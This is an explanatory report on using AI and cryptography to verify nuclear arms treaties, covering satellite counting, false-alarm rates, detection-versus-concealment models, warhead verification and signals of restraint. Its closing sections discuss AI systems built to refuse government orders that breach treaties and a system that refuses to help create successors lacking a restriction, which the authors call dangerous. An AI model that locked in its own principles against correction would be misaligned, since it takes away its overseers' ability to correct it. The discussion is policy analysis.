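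Warheads are the hardest to count. A treaty could assume that each type of missile carries a fixed number, much as New START counted one warhead per bomber, but a country could then load more. Alternatively, the other side could choose a missile, and crews could uncover its front so that satellites could photograph the re-entry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The images would show the number of casings but not whether they held nuclear warheads or were decoys, so the count would give only the maximum number of warheads on that missile.

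Even so, random checks could reveal a large violation. Say a country has 300 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 30 of them. Eighteen checks a year, the number of inspections New START allowed, would have about an 86% chance of including at least one of the 30. If it had overloaded only three missiles, the chance would be about 17%. Remote checks disturb a base less than visits do, so Morić and Korda think a treaty could allow more. Fifty checks a year would raise the chance of catching one of the three to about 42%. These figures assume that crews who learned of a check could not remove the extra warheads before the satellite arrived.

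The plan also covers warheads in storage, which New START did not limit. Comparing two radar satellite images of a road can reveal small changes in its surface, and AI could flag unusual patterns. The host could make traffic easier to detect by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying heavy chains across them. The images would show that trucks had moved but not what they carried, and a country could probably still move a few weapons unnoticed.

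Morić and Korda's best evidence that remote monitoring can work comes from New START's last years, when US officials could still confidently rule out large Russian violations at least two years after the last inspection, without Russian help. But those officials could draw on more than a decade of earlier data exchanges and inspections. That knowledge becomes less useful as forces change, and they would have no such record for China. Morić and Korda accept that their plan would at first be less likely to detect violations than a treaty with inspections, but think detection would improve as monitors learned each base's normal routine.

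### Results from tests of AI

Inspectors already use AI to check civilian nuclear plants, though this is easier than monitoring nuclear forces because plant operators let them install cameras inside. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, checks that nobody diverts material from peaceful use. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new tool cut the number of events that inspectors had to review by hand from 700 to 11 in a six-month period. The centre developed the tool and says that it still spots everything that matters, but gives no figure for missed events.

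Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, explain that the tool needs a separate model for each camera and area of interest. Facilities differ a lot and few labelled pictures exist for training, so the team starts with a general vision model and has inspectors train a small classifier on top of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does similar work worldwide, reports that it maintained over 1,300 cameras in 2021, so it would need more than a thousand such models. Newer general-purpose models might reduce this work. In a training exercise, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026, *FatCat*) tried software that lets reviewers search surveillance images by typing a description.

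Test-ban monitoring has better data on errors, because experts have checked years of automatic detections by hand. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors, and its software combines signals from different seismic stations into possible events. The software often combines unrelated signals. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 587,407 of these automatic events from 2013 to 2023, 58% of which experts had rejected.

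The researchers trained several models to predict the experts' decisions and tested them on 61,658 events from the last year of data. A station that recorded nothing turned out to be an important clue, since a real event of a given size and place should have reached some stations and not others. With each model set to keep 95% of the real events, the results were:

| Model | False events it rejected |
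|---|---|
| Simple model that ignores which stations recorded nothing | 30% |
| Explainable model that uses this clue | 59% |
| Most accurate model, which is harder to explain | 72% |

If the share of false events in the test year was typical, the CTBTO's software produced about 36,000 false events that year. The most accurate model would leave analysts with about 10,000 to reject by hand, and the explainable one with about 15,000. Either would throw out nearly 1,300 real events. Almost all would be earthquakes, but a small secret test could be among them, so it would be safer to use the models only to set the order in which analysts review events. The researchers kept location out of the final decision because a rule that rejected more events from certain places could show a cheater where to test.

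An analyst still has to tell explosions from earthquakes. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita and Denolle, 2025) compared several methods on more than 70,000 events in the Pacific Northwest. The best were neural networks that used spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025), the best model sorted events into seven types, including nuclear explosions, with 93.5% accuracy. At that accuracy, a model classifying 25,000 events a year would mislabel about 1,600, though only some of those errors would be false reports of a nuclear test.

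Software that works only with distant sensors may be unable to identify very small explosions, because their faint signals may not contain enough information. The CTBTO (2026) says its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In 1963, US officials thought the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons, ten times that size, according to The Harvard Crimson. The network did record two tiny events 12 seconds apart on 22 June 2020, when the United States says China tested a nuclear device. US officials say China muffled the signal by setting off the device in a large cavity, a method called decoupling, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO says it cannot tell from these data what caused the events. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* explains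 that satellite images did not settle the matter either.

Inspectors could learn much more from AI if they could visit the test site. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 66 million measurements of the radiation that remains after tiny nuclear tests inside a steel vessel. Their model estimated the size of the explosion with an average error of about 12%, even for measurements taken up to a year later. When it checked whether explosions exceeded a set limit, it made most of its mistakes near that limit. With a limit of 10 kilograms of TNT, it wrongly cleared 2% of 13-kilogram explosions and wrongly flagged 13% of 9-kilogram ones. The team has not tried the method on a real test, and inspectors would have to place a detector 20 centimetres from the vessel, which a country that has just refused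 inspectors is unlikely to allow.

### How many alarms would be real

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose software monitors 100,000 sites, five of which contain violations, and it detects 95% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 4.75 of the five violations and about 1,000 compliant sites, so only about one alarm in 200 will be real.

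| Sites watched | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 10 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 10 | about 1 in 3 |

Analysts could look closely at 15 alarms and raise the worst cases with the other government, but they could not do this with a thousand. The other side would soon stop listening to a government that made hundreds of false accusations.

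The last row shows why information from the monitored state is useful. If declarations and notifications let analysts narrow the search from 100,000 sites to 1,000 without leaving out any violations, they help as much as software that produces a hundredth of the false alarms. But a state that intends to cheat will leave its secret sites out of its declarations, so analysts would still need a way to search the rest of the country.

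A second sensor can also help. If analysts checked every alarm with a different kind of satellite that also had a 1% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, about 10 false alarms and 4.5 real ones would remain. Morić and Korda's plan to follow up radar images with optical ones works this way. The calculation assumes the two sensors make unrelated mistakes, but a warehouse that looks like a missile garrison might cause a false alarm in both.

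### Why large violations are easier to find

A country that wanted a military advantage would have to hide many weapons, which helps the monitor. If a single hidden site has a 20% chance of discovery (a confirmed violation, not just an alarm), the cheater will probably get away with it. With five sites, each with an independent 20% chance, the monitor has a 67% chance of finding at least one. With 20 sites, the chance is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

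Finding one site would justify a closer search and give the other side a reason to prepare its response, though it would not reveal how many other sites there were. But if the chance of discovery over ten years is 20% and the cheater needs two years to prepare a breakout, the monitor will probably not find out in time.

The chances of detecting each site may not be independent either. A country would probably use the same kind of camouflage at all of them, and if it had a copy of the monitor's software, it could test the camouflage against that software. If there were a 30% chance that the camouflage worked everywhere, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 sites would fall from 99% to 69%. Monitors can reduce this risk by combining satellites with intercepted signals, human sources and purchase records, because netting over a building doesn't hide an order for missile parts.

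### What better software would leave unsettled

Training data are scarcest for the objects that monitors most want to find. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset* uses artificial pictures of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, because real pictures are rare. Pictures of secret warhead stores are rarer still. Software can instead learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as road repairs or the arrival of a new base commander.

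A government that accuses a nuclear power of cheating has to explain why. Cohen and colleagues built their explainable model for this reason, though it rejected fewer false events than the best model. Experts at a workshop described in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) judged that AI could not replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state was complying. More capable models may make fewer mistakes than inspectors, but an accused government will still expect officials to show it the evidence.

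A government can publish commercial satellite images without revealing what its own satellites can see. These images also let the side behind in AI check the leader's claims. But AI can produce convincing fakes, and *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* lists manipulated satellite images among the risks. A cheater could publish altered images to cast doubt on real ones. Two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which satellites to use and by keeping protected copies of the original data. They would also have to agree on what to leave out, since an image that proves compliance may also help an attacker choose targets.

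The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a violation. The test-ban treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, but the nuclear powers mostly accept an American interpretation that bans any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The radiation method measures the size of the explosion, which does not always show whether the chain reaction sustained itself. Its developers suggest that governments might therefore reconsider the rule, perhaps in favour of a yield limit that they could check.

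Officials would face similar choices with missiles and warheads. If software estimated that Russia had between 1,500 and 1,650 deployed warheads when the limit was 1,550, they would have to decide whether to complain, ask for another display or accept the uncertainty. Morić and Korda think a refusal to explain suspicious activity is often better evidence of cheating than anything an inspector is likely to see. They also note that New START's eighteen inspections a year reflected only its negotiators' judgment of what was enough.

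### A race between hiding and finding

AI can help a cheater as well as a monitor. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, December 2025) uses a model to compare how fast cheating and monitoring might improve. The model covers countries without nuclear weapons that might build them in secret, using AI in place of some of the experts they lack.

The model gives hiding technology a score *P*, which starts at 20, and detection technology a score *D*, which starts at 50. The chance of discovering a secret programme is

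0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(0.4(*P* − *D*)))

In the model, states start secret programmes at an assumed rate of one every twenty years. A programme is about 98% likely to be discovered when the detection score is ten points above the hiding score, 55% likely when the scores are equal and 12% likely when the hiding score is ten points higher. The hiding score rises quickly and then levels off below 120. The detection score rises in steps, by five points in the third year and four in the seventh, because governments tend to pay for better monitoring only after a crisis.

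The risk of an undetected secret programme depends mainly on when hiding technology overtakes detection. If hiding technology initially doubles every three years, it overtakes detection after about 6.3 years, leaving 3.7 years of a decade in which a secret programme would probably succeed. At 0.05 attempts a year, each with a 90% chance of going undetected, the expected number of undetected attempts in that period is about 0.17, which means a 16% chance of at least one. If hiding technology doubles every seven months instead, it overtakes detection in about a year.

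Allison and Herzog also test a crash programme that improves detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years. In another version, the rate at which states try to build weapons can rise up to fourfold once hiding has become much easier. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years.

| Hiding technology doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, more states try | Crash programme, more states try |
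|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The crash programme almost removes the risk in the slowest case but hardly helps in the fastest case unless more states start trying. The slowest case assumes that AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a level the best models have already passed.

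As Allison and Herzog say, these percentages are not forecasts. They chose the starting scores to reflect the view that detection is ahead today, and their model assumes that AI steadily improves hiding while improvements in detection have to wait for governments. The Euratom tool suggests that inspectors can benefit quickly too. Physical limits also matter more for the United States, Russia and China than for a country building its first bomb. A violation large enough to change the balance between them would need missiles, storage sites and crews that satellites could find.

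The model's most useful result for a nuclear treaty is that, when hiding improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. Allison and Herzog therefore want agreements to include standing technical bodies that can revise monitoring methods as technology changes. If the treaty text specified the monitoring software, that software might be out of date before the treaty entered into force.

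## When monitoring also helps an attacker

Images that let a government count its rival's missile trucks can also help it target them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states so rarely limit their weapons mainly because information that proves compliance can also help an enemy attack. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

### Enough access, but not too much

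Coe and Vaynman ask why governments refuse to let inspectors in, even though inspections can make cheating visible. Arms control is usually said to be rare because each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for that refusal.

In their model, one state might build new weapons and the other monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state can attack, start an arms race or offer its rival a share of whatever they are disputing. The rival decides whether to admit monitors and whether to spend *k* on a secret weapons programme, which has a chance *λ* of succeeding in that period. If the programme has not succeeded yet, the monitoring state detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when the rival has admitted monitors. A cheater loses its reward for complying, worth at most *S*, if its programme is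 detected or succeeds, but success also brings a military gain worth *G*. Leaving aside that later gains count for slightly less, the rival complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

If *S* is 1, *G* is 4, *k* is 0.1 and the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the monitoring state needs at least a 22% chance of detecting the programme. If AI sped up weapons development and doubled the chance of success to 20%, the monitoring state would need about a 63% chance of detection.

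More access makes the monitoring state more likely to detect cheating, but it also helps that state learn how to fight its rival more effectively. If the monitoring state learns enough, it will do better by attacking than by keeping the treaty. A treaty is therefore possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the state that grants it.

In the model, the two sides would always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing useful to an attacker, even if one of them could quickly build a decisive weapon. Inspectors could look everywhere, so the monitoring state would be no worse off than without a treaty, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. This should encourage negotiators worried about breakout, but it assumes that the treaty covers whatever is shifting the balance. For example, perfect inspections of missile silos would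 not stop a leader in AI from improving the software that finds its rival's missile trucks.

### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to places connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security, such as his palaces. The agency that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while trying to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

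Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have kept watch on those factories. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies it had.

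In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors enforcing a ban on intermediate-range missiles could go anywhere at any time. It later realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The INF Treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower access. At a Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

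These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the cases are important, but the trade-off may not have caused all of that spending. Other obstacles can also stop a deal. The Reykjavik summit, for instance, failed over tests of missile defences, not inspections. Some scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hardliners at home can block treaties mainly because governments refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy them.

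### Three tests for a monitoring technology

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks how new technology changes the trade-off, and proposes three tests.

Whether monitoring technology also helps an attacker depends partly on whether it lets a state see more without its rival's permission. States already photograph each other's bases from space, so using the same pictures to check a treaty creates no new danger.

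Another is what she calls demonstrable control, which means that the inspecting state can limit what its equipment collects and prove to the host that it has done so. This is easier with a fixed camera, which has a known field of view, than with a human inspector, who can look around and remember things. In the 1980s, American experts worried even about inspectors' shoes, because the Soviet Union had once used metal filings from the floor of an aircraft plant to learn about the materials used there.

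The last test is whether the technology makes things easier to hide. A treaty is harder to agree on when states can hide violations, but easier when they can hide secrets unrelated to it. Vaynman thinks most methods of concealment will hide both.

| | Small satellites | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring without permission | Much better | Better because analysis is faster, but prone to unexpected errors |
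| Demonstrable control | Hardly matters, since satellites need no access | Much worse |
| Hiding violations | Mostly harder, though a cheater can design decoys around known satellites | Easier, through fake images and ways to fool software |
| Hiding other secrets | Harder, so inspections have less left to reveal | Perhaps slightly easier |
| Vaynman's overall verdict | Agreements more likely | Agreements less likely |

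She also expects AI to make treaties that rely only on satellites easier to reach. The difficulty comes when inspectors need access. A host used to have a fair idea of what it had to conceal, but AI can combine small details from many sources, so the host can no longer tell which details are dangerous to reveal. The inspecting state cannot easily reassure the host, since explaining how its software works might reveal its own military secrets.

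Vaynman doubted AI's reliability because small changes to a picture could fool image-recognition software. Models have improved a great deal since 2021, so AI is probably more useful for satellite monitoring than she expected. But inspectors can also learn more from the same photograph with a more capable model, which makes a host country's fears about inspections more reasonable.

### How better software can remove a deal

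Suppose a treaty needs at least 10 inspections a year to deter cheating, and the inspected state will tolerate up to 14. A deal is possible at any number from 10 to 14. Now suppose AI makes each inspection informative enough that 5 would deter cheating, but also triples what each one reveals to a potential attacker. If the inspected state will accept only as much total exposure as before, it will tolerate 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7 inspections. That is fewer than the 5 required, so no deal is possible even though monitoring has improved.

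In general, this deal survives if the change in the number of inspections needed, multiplied by the change in what each one reveals, is no more than 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4. Here the product is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Several changes could restore the deal:

| | Inspections needed | Exposure per visit | Inspections tolerated | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 14 | Yes |
| With AI | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | No |
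| Equipment collects less unrelated information | 5 | 2.5 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Heavier penalties mean fewer checks are enough | 4 | 3 | 4.7 | Yes |
| The host's forces become harder to attack, so it accepts a total exposure of 18 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Yes |

The last row suggests that a larger permitted force or limits on missile defence could also make inspections more acceptable. The example assumes that every visit reveals the same amount, but a second visit to the same base might reveal less than the first, or more if software compares the two.

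### When one side learns more from each visit

Treaties usually give both sides the same inspection rights, but equal rights expose the laggard in AI more if the leader learns more from each visit. For example, if the leader learns three units of useful information per visit and the laggard learns one, 10 visits each would give the leader 30 units and the laggard 10.

The laggard would also need more visits to check the leader, because its software is worse. If the laggard made 10 visits and the leader made 5, the laggard's exposure would fall to 15 units, just above the 14 it can accept. Unequal quotas could therefore solve most of the problem, though American senators might dislike a treaty that gave Russia or China twice as many inspections as the United States.

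In practice, the laggard does not know how much the leader can learn. If it fears that each visit might reveal five times as much as before, it will accept only 2.8 visits. The leader could promise not to bring its best software on visits, but its analysts could still use that software later on the inspectors' notes and measurements.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm closed societies more than open ones, because more of what inspectors see there is secret. China and Russia are more closed than the United States and also trail it in AI, so they have two reasons to be wary of inspections.

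### What satellites have already given away

Inspections add less danger when they reveal what satellites can already see. Vaynman points out that a base's location is no longer much of a secret when anyone can buy pictures of it. That removes most of the trade-off for the locations of silos, but not for their contents. An attacker that knew which of China's new silos held missiles would need less than a third as many warheads to hit them. China would reveal this if it opened every hatch for a satellite. It could safely open a few silos chosen at random if it could move missiles between silos afterwards.

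Mobile missiles are harder to count without helping an attacker. Satellites can photograph the trucks that carry them in their garrisons, and verifying a treaty does not require tracking them on patrol. But the most reliable way to count the trucks would be to assemble the whole force at once, which would also make it easiest to destroy. A country could instead show a tenth of its trucks at a time and leave the rest dispersed. Each truck would then need its own mark so that nobody counted it twice, and the other side would have to accept not seeing the whole force at once.

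Monitoring submarines should help an attacker less, as long as it stops at the harbour. Satellites can count them there, so verifying a limit on their number doesn't require following them to sea. The main risk is a rule requiring navies to announce each departure, because a rival could have an attack submarine waiting outside the port. Navies could reduce this risk by reporting departures days later.

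### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Satellite images cannot show what is inside a warhead, and no state has yet verified under a treaty that another state dismantled its warheads. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built.

An information barrier is a device that takes a secret measurement and shows inspectors only a limited result. The host may fear that the device secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to approve a fake. Both fears are hard to rule out because modern chips contain millions of parts too small to check by X-ray.

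*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit built from about 500 ordinary electronic parts instead of chips. Each part is large enough to test individually, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The device sends neutrons through an object and times their arrival. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive about 56 microseconds after each pulse. The circuit counts neutrons in a narrow window around that time and in a later window for comparison, and inspectors see only the two totals.

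The ratio between the totals was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. The difference was six times the statistical uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the objects were thin plates, much simpler than a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues have not tested plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also have not worked out how to certify the detector and the neutron source.

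To guard against tampering, the inspecting side could supply several copies of the device and let the host take apart all but two. With *n* copies, the chance that the host misses a doctored pair is 2 ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, by showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, did this with detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles:

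1. The host secretly preloads sets of detectors with bubbles that form the negative of a real warhead's neutron image.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to use with a known real warhead and which to use with each object under inspection.
3. Neutrons pass through each object and add its image to the negative. If the object is real, the two cancel out and every detector shows about the same number of bubbles, which says nothing about the design.

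A host with a fake warhead could prepare a falsified negative to match it, but could not be sure that the inspector would pair the two. With ten objects and a 10% chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, cheating would succeed at most 19% of the time. Two independent rounds would cut that to about 4%.

The experiment used small cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. An identical arrangement produced only random variation. The system clearly detected cubes swapped from left to right, an extra steel cube and a missing one. The evidence was weaker when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, because a genuine object would produce such a result by chance about 1.3% of the time.

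In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) protected the secret differently. They placed a filter in the beam whose composition inspectors don't know, so inspectors can work out only the combined contents of the filter and the object. Their experiment showed that the method can compare two objects, and they calculated that a filter with one or two kilograms of plutonium would hide anything useful about a warhead.

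All these methods compare an object with a template, a warhead that inspectors already believe is real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that a false template would make every later measurement worthless. Inspectors could choose the template at random from a deployed missile, but the host would have to let them near its missiles.

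In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose training a neural network on simulated warheads so that it can recognise real ones, including designs for which inspectors have no template. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the team had completed only the first step and could not publish classified data on the warheads. Under a treaty, that secrecy would make it hard for inspectors to check what the network had learned. But the project shows that Chinese weapons scientists are working on the same problem as their American counterparts.

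### Sealed declarations and delayed data

These devices protect a warhead's design. A state that is behind in AI may worry more about handing over a list of its weapons' locations, which most ambitious treaties would require.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, suggest that a state could declare all its sites and weapons at the start in encrypted form, then reveal them one part at a time as inspections and talks progressed. The state could not change the list later, and if relations broke down, the rest would stay encrypted. This would suit a state that is behind in AI and doubts the leader's long-term intentions.

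*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a working prototype that tracks individual warheads. Whenever a warhead moved or went for maintenance, its owner would send the other side a short code computed from the record. The other side could not work out the record from the code, but if the owner later altered the record, it would no longer match. A mathematical proof would show that the event obeyed the treaty's rules. The other side could later ask to see specific details, such as the place and type of one event, without seeing the rest.

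In tests, the computer took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, and the recipient took less than 0.04 seconds to check it. At that rate, a treaty with 10,000 updates a day would need roughly 260 such computers, which any nuclear power could afford. Researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

A valid proof cannot show whether the owner has undeclared warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that governments keep accurate inventories because losing track of a warhead is dangerous, and that a false second set of records would be risky to maintain. A treaty would still need inspections or intelligence to look for undeclared warheads.

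The same technique allows a state to delay releasing its data. It could commit to a missile truck's position today and reveal it next week. A truck that drove for eight hours at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 480 kilometres away by then, so the old position would be a poor target. Delay is less effective at hiding crews' habits, because software could analyse months of old positions and predict where they tend to hide. Revealing only a few randomly chosen records would reduce that risk.

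### Equipment that both sides can trust

Vaynman proposes that rivals build monitoring tools together. Neither side would believe the other's claims about a finished AI system, but experts from both sides who had designed one together would know what it could collect. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on technical projects even when relations were tense, and members of the test-ban treaty know in detail how its sensors work. A joint AI tool would be harder to build, because each side would also have to check the training data for examples that taught the software to overlook certain weapons.

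AI models have recently become much better at writing machine-checkable proofs that a program behaves as its designers specified. This suggests that two governments could use similar proofs to show that an inspection device's software displays only the agreed result and keeps nothing else. A proof about a program does not rule out a hidden circuit in the chip that runs it, so Kowitt and colleagues' simple parts would still be useful.

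AI is also finding weaknesses in cryptography, which makes sealed declarations riskier. A declaration may have to stay secret for decades, and a rival can keep a copy until somebody breaks the code.

Perry and Zhukov's system combines an American and a Russian cryptographic function, so a forger would have to defeat both. The system protects less well against spying, because a rival that could reverse either function might be able to read the record. The danger is greater for the side that is behind in AI, since the leading side may find such a weakness first and keep it secret.

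## Whether AI could make promises harder to break

Inspections and sealed declarations can show the laggard that the leader has broken a treaty, but they can't stop the leader from doing so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement, the response to violations. Detection may be enough while the laggard can still rearm in time. Once the leader is too strong to punish, it will keep a treaty only if it wants to or has lost the ability to break it.

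In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could give its rivals this kind of assurance. Under the strategy they call restraint, the United States would commit never to threaten another state's survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. It would do this for its own safety, since a rival that expects to be crushed may attack first. A nuclear treaty could include a version of this commitment, such as a promise not to use AI to prepare a disarming strike.

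### Why a rival might not believe the promise

A promise that a state makes now has to bind it later, when it is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, which is a version of the commitment problem. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy has grown tenfold. A government's good behaviour towards rivals that can retaliate is also weak evidence of how it will treat rivals that can't.

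Intentions also change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift problem." Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so rivals may assume the worst about how a president would use it.

In their model, the laggard refrains from a preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than the harm the laggard would suffer from the war divided by the harm it would suffer from being dominated. If war would do it 20 units of harm and domination 100, it will accept a risk of up to 20%. If each change of president brings a 10% chance of an aggressive one, the risk is 19% after two changes and 27% after three.

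This calculation applies to promises that work by revealing what a government wants. If even an aggressive government would lose more than it could gain by breaking the promise, a change of president makes no difference, unless the new president values dominance more than that government would.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Political scientists call an action a costly signal if its cost makes a statement of intent more believable. Patell and Guest divide these signals into four standard kinds.

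| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Would it deter an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly promises never to use AI to disarm a rival | Only if the damage to its reputation outweighs the gain |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making AI respect other states' sovereignty | No |
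| Instalment cost | In the future, whatever it does | The government commits to funding that research every year | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The government deposits valuable assets with a third country | Only if the deposit is worth more than the gain |

An aggressive leader would be willing to pay a sunk cost while it waited for its advantage to arrive. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 5, and dominating its rivals would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 15, because peace also gives it time to become able to dominate its rivals. The laggard therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of government it faces. Instalments have the same problem, because the leader owes them whether or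 not it keeps its word.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the leader loses something only if it breaks its promise. In this example the loss would have to be at least 10. That would deter both kinds of government from breaking the promise, though the laggard still wouldn't know which kind it faced.

Damage to its reputation alone is unlikely to keep a state from breaking a promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gains from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need those deals.

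Congress could make a first strike politically riskier for the president by requiring the president to consult it beforehand. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might involve no troops and end within hours. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

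### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee, in Patell and Guest's terms, is a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to attack. The leader could make sure its AI systems lack the abilities needed for an attack, such as designing new weapons or breaking into command networks. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for an attack, whoever gives the order.

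A guarantee of this kind would reassure a rival completely if the rival believed it. But general-purpose models tend to pick up dangerous abilities as they improve, so developers would have to remove those abilities. The leader would also have to prove that it had no other advanced system in a secret data centre. Even then, a model that refuses to design weapons could help engineers build cheaper radar satellites, which the armed forces could use to track missile trucks without the model's further help.

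Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a promise by the leader in AI not to develop technology that would undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A ban on advanced missile defences would be fairly practical, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. Ruling out methods nobody has thought of yet would require monitoring the leader's entire research effort.

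Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to like this promise because it lets them keep developing AI. But a state that is behind may prefer to bargain for limits on the lead itself while it still has leverage.

### Writing sovereignty into model specifications

A model specification is a developer's document setting out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their specifications and train their models to refuse requests that violate it. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter.

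China would have to trust that developers had trained their models this way and that the Pentagon used the same models. It could read the published specification and test the public version. But anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo this kind of training. China could hardly confirm that nobody had altered the military copy without access to classified computers.

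The measure works better as a way for the government to bind itself. The government could adopt a public procedure for changing the specification, and auditors could record every time officials removed the restriction. Officials who wanted to misuse a model would then have to break their own rules first, and more people would know about it.

Each new model would need the same training. In principle, developers could build a system that refuses to help create any successor that lacks the restriction. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult, and dangerous if it succeeded, because people need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same method to lock in bad principles.

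### AI systems that follow treaties

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose AI agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. Imagine a treaty that bans tracking a rival's missile trucks on patrol, and an officer who tells an agent to find them. The agent would go through several steps:

1. It looks for treaty provisions that the order might breach.
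2. It works out what the provision means, and consults the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal if the text is unclear.
3. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
4. It refuses if the risk is too high, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

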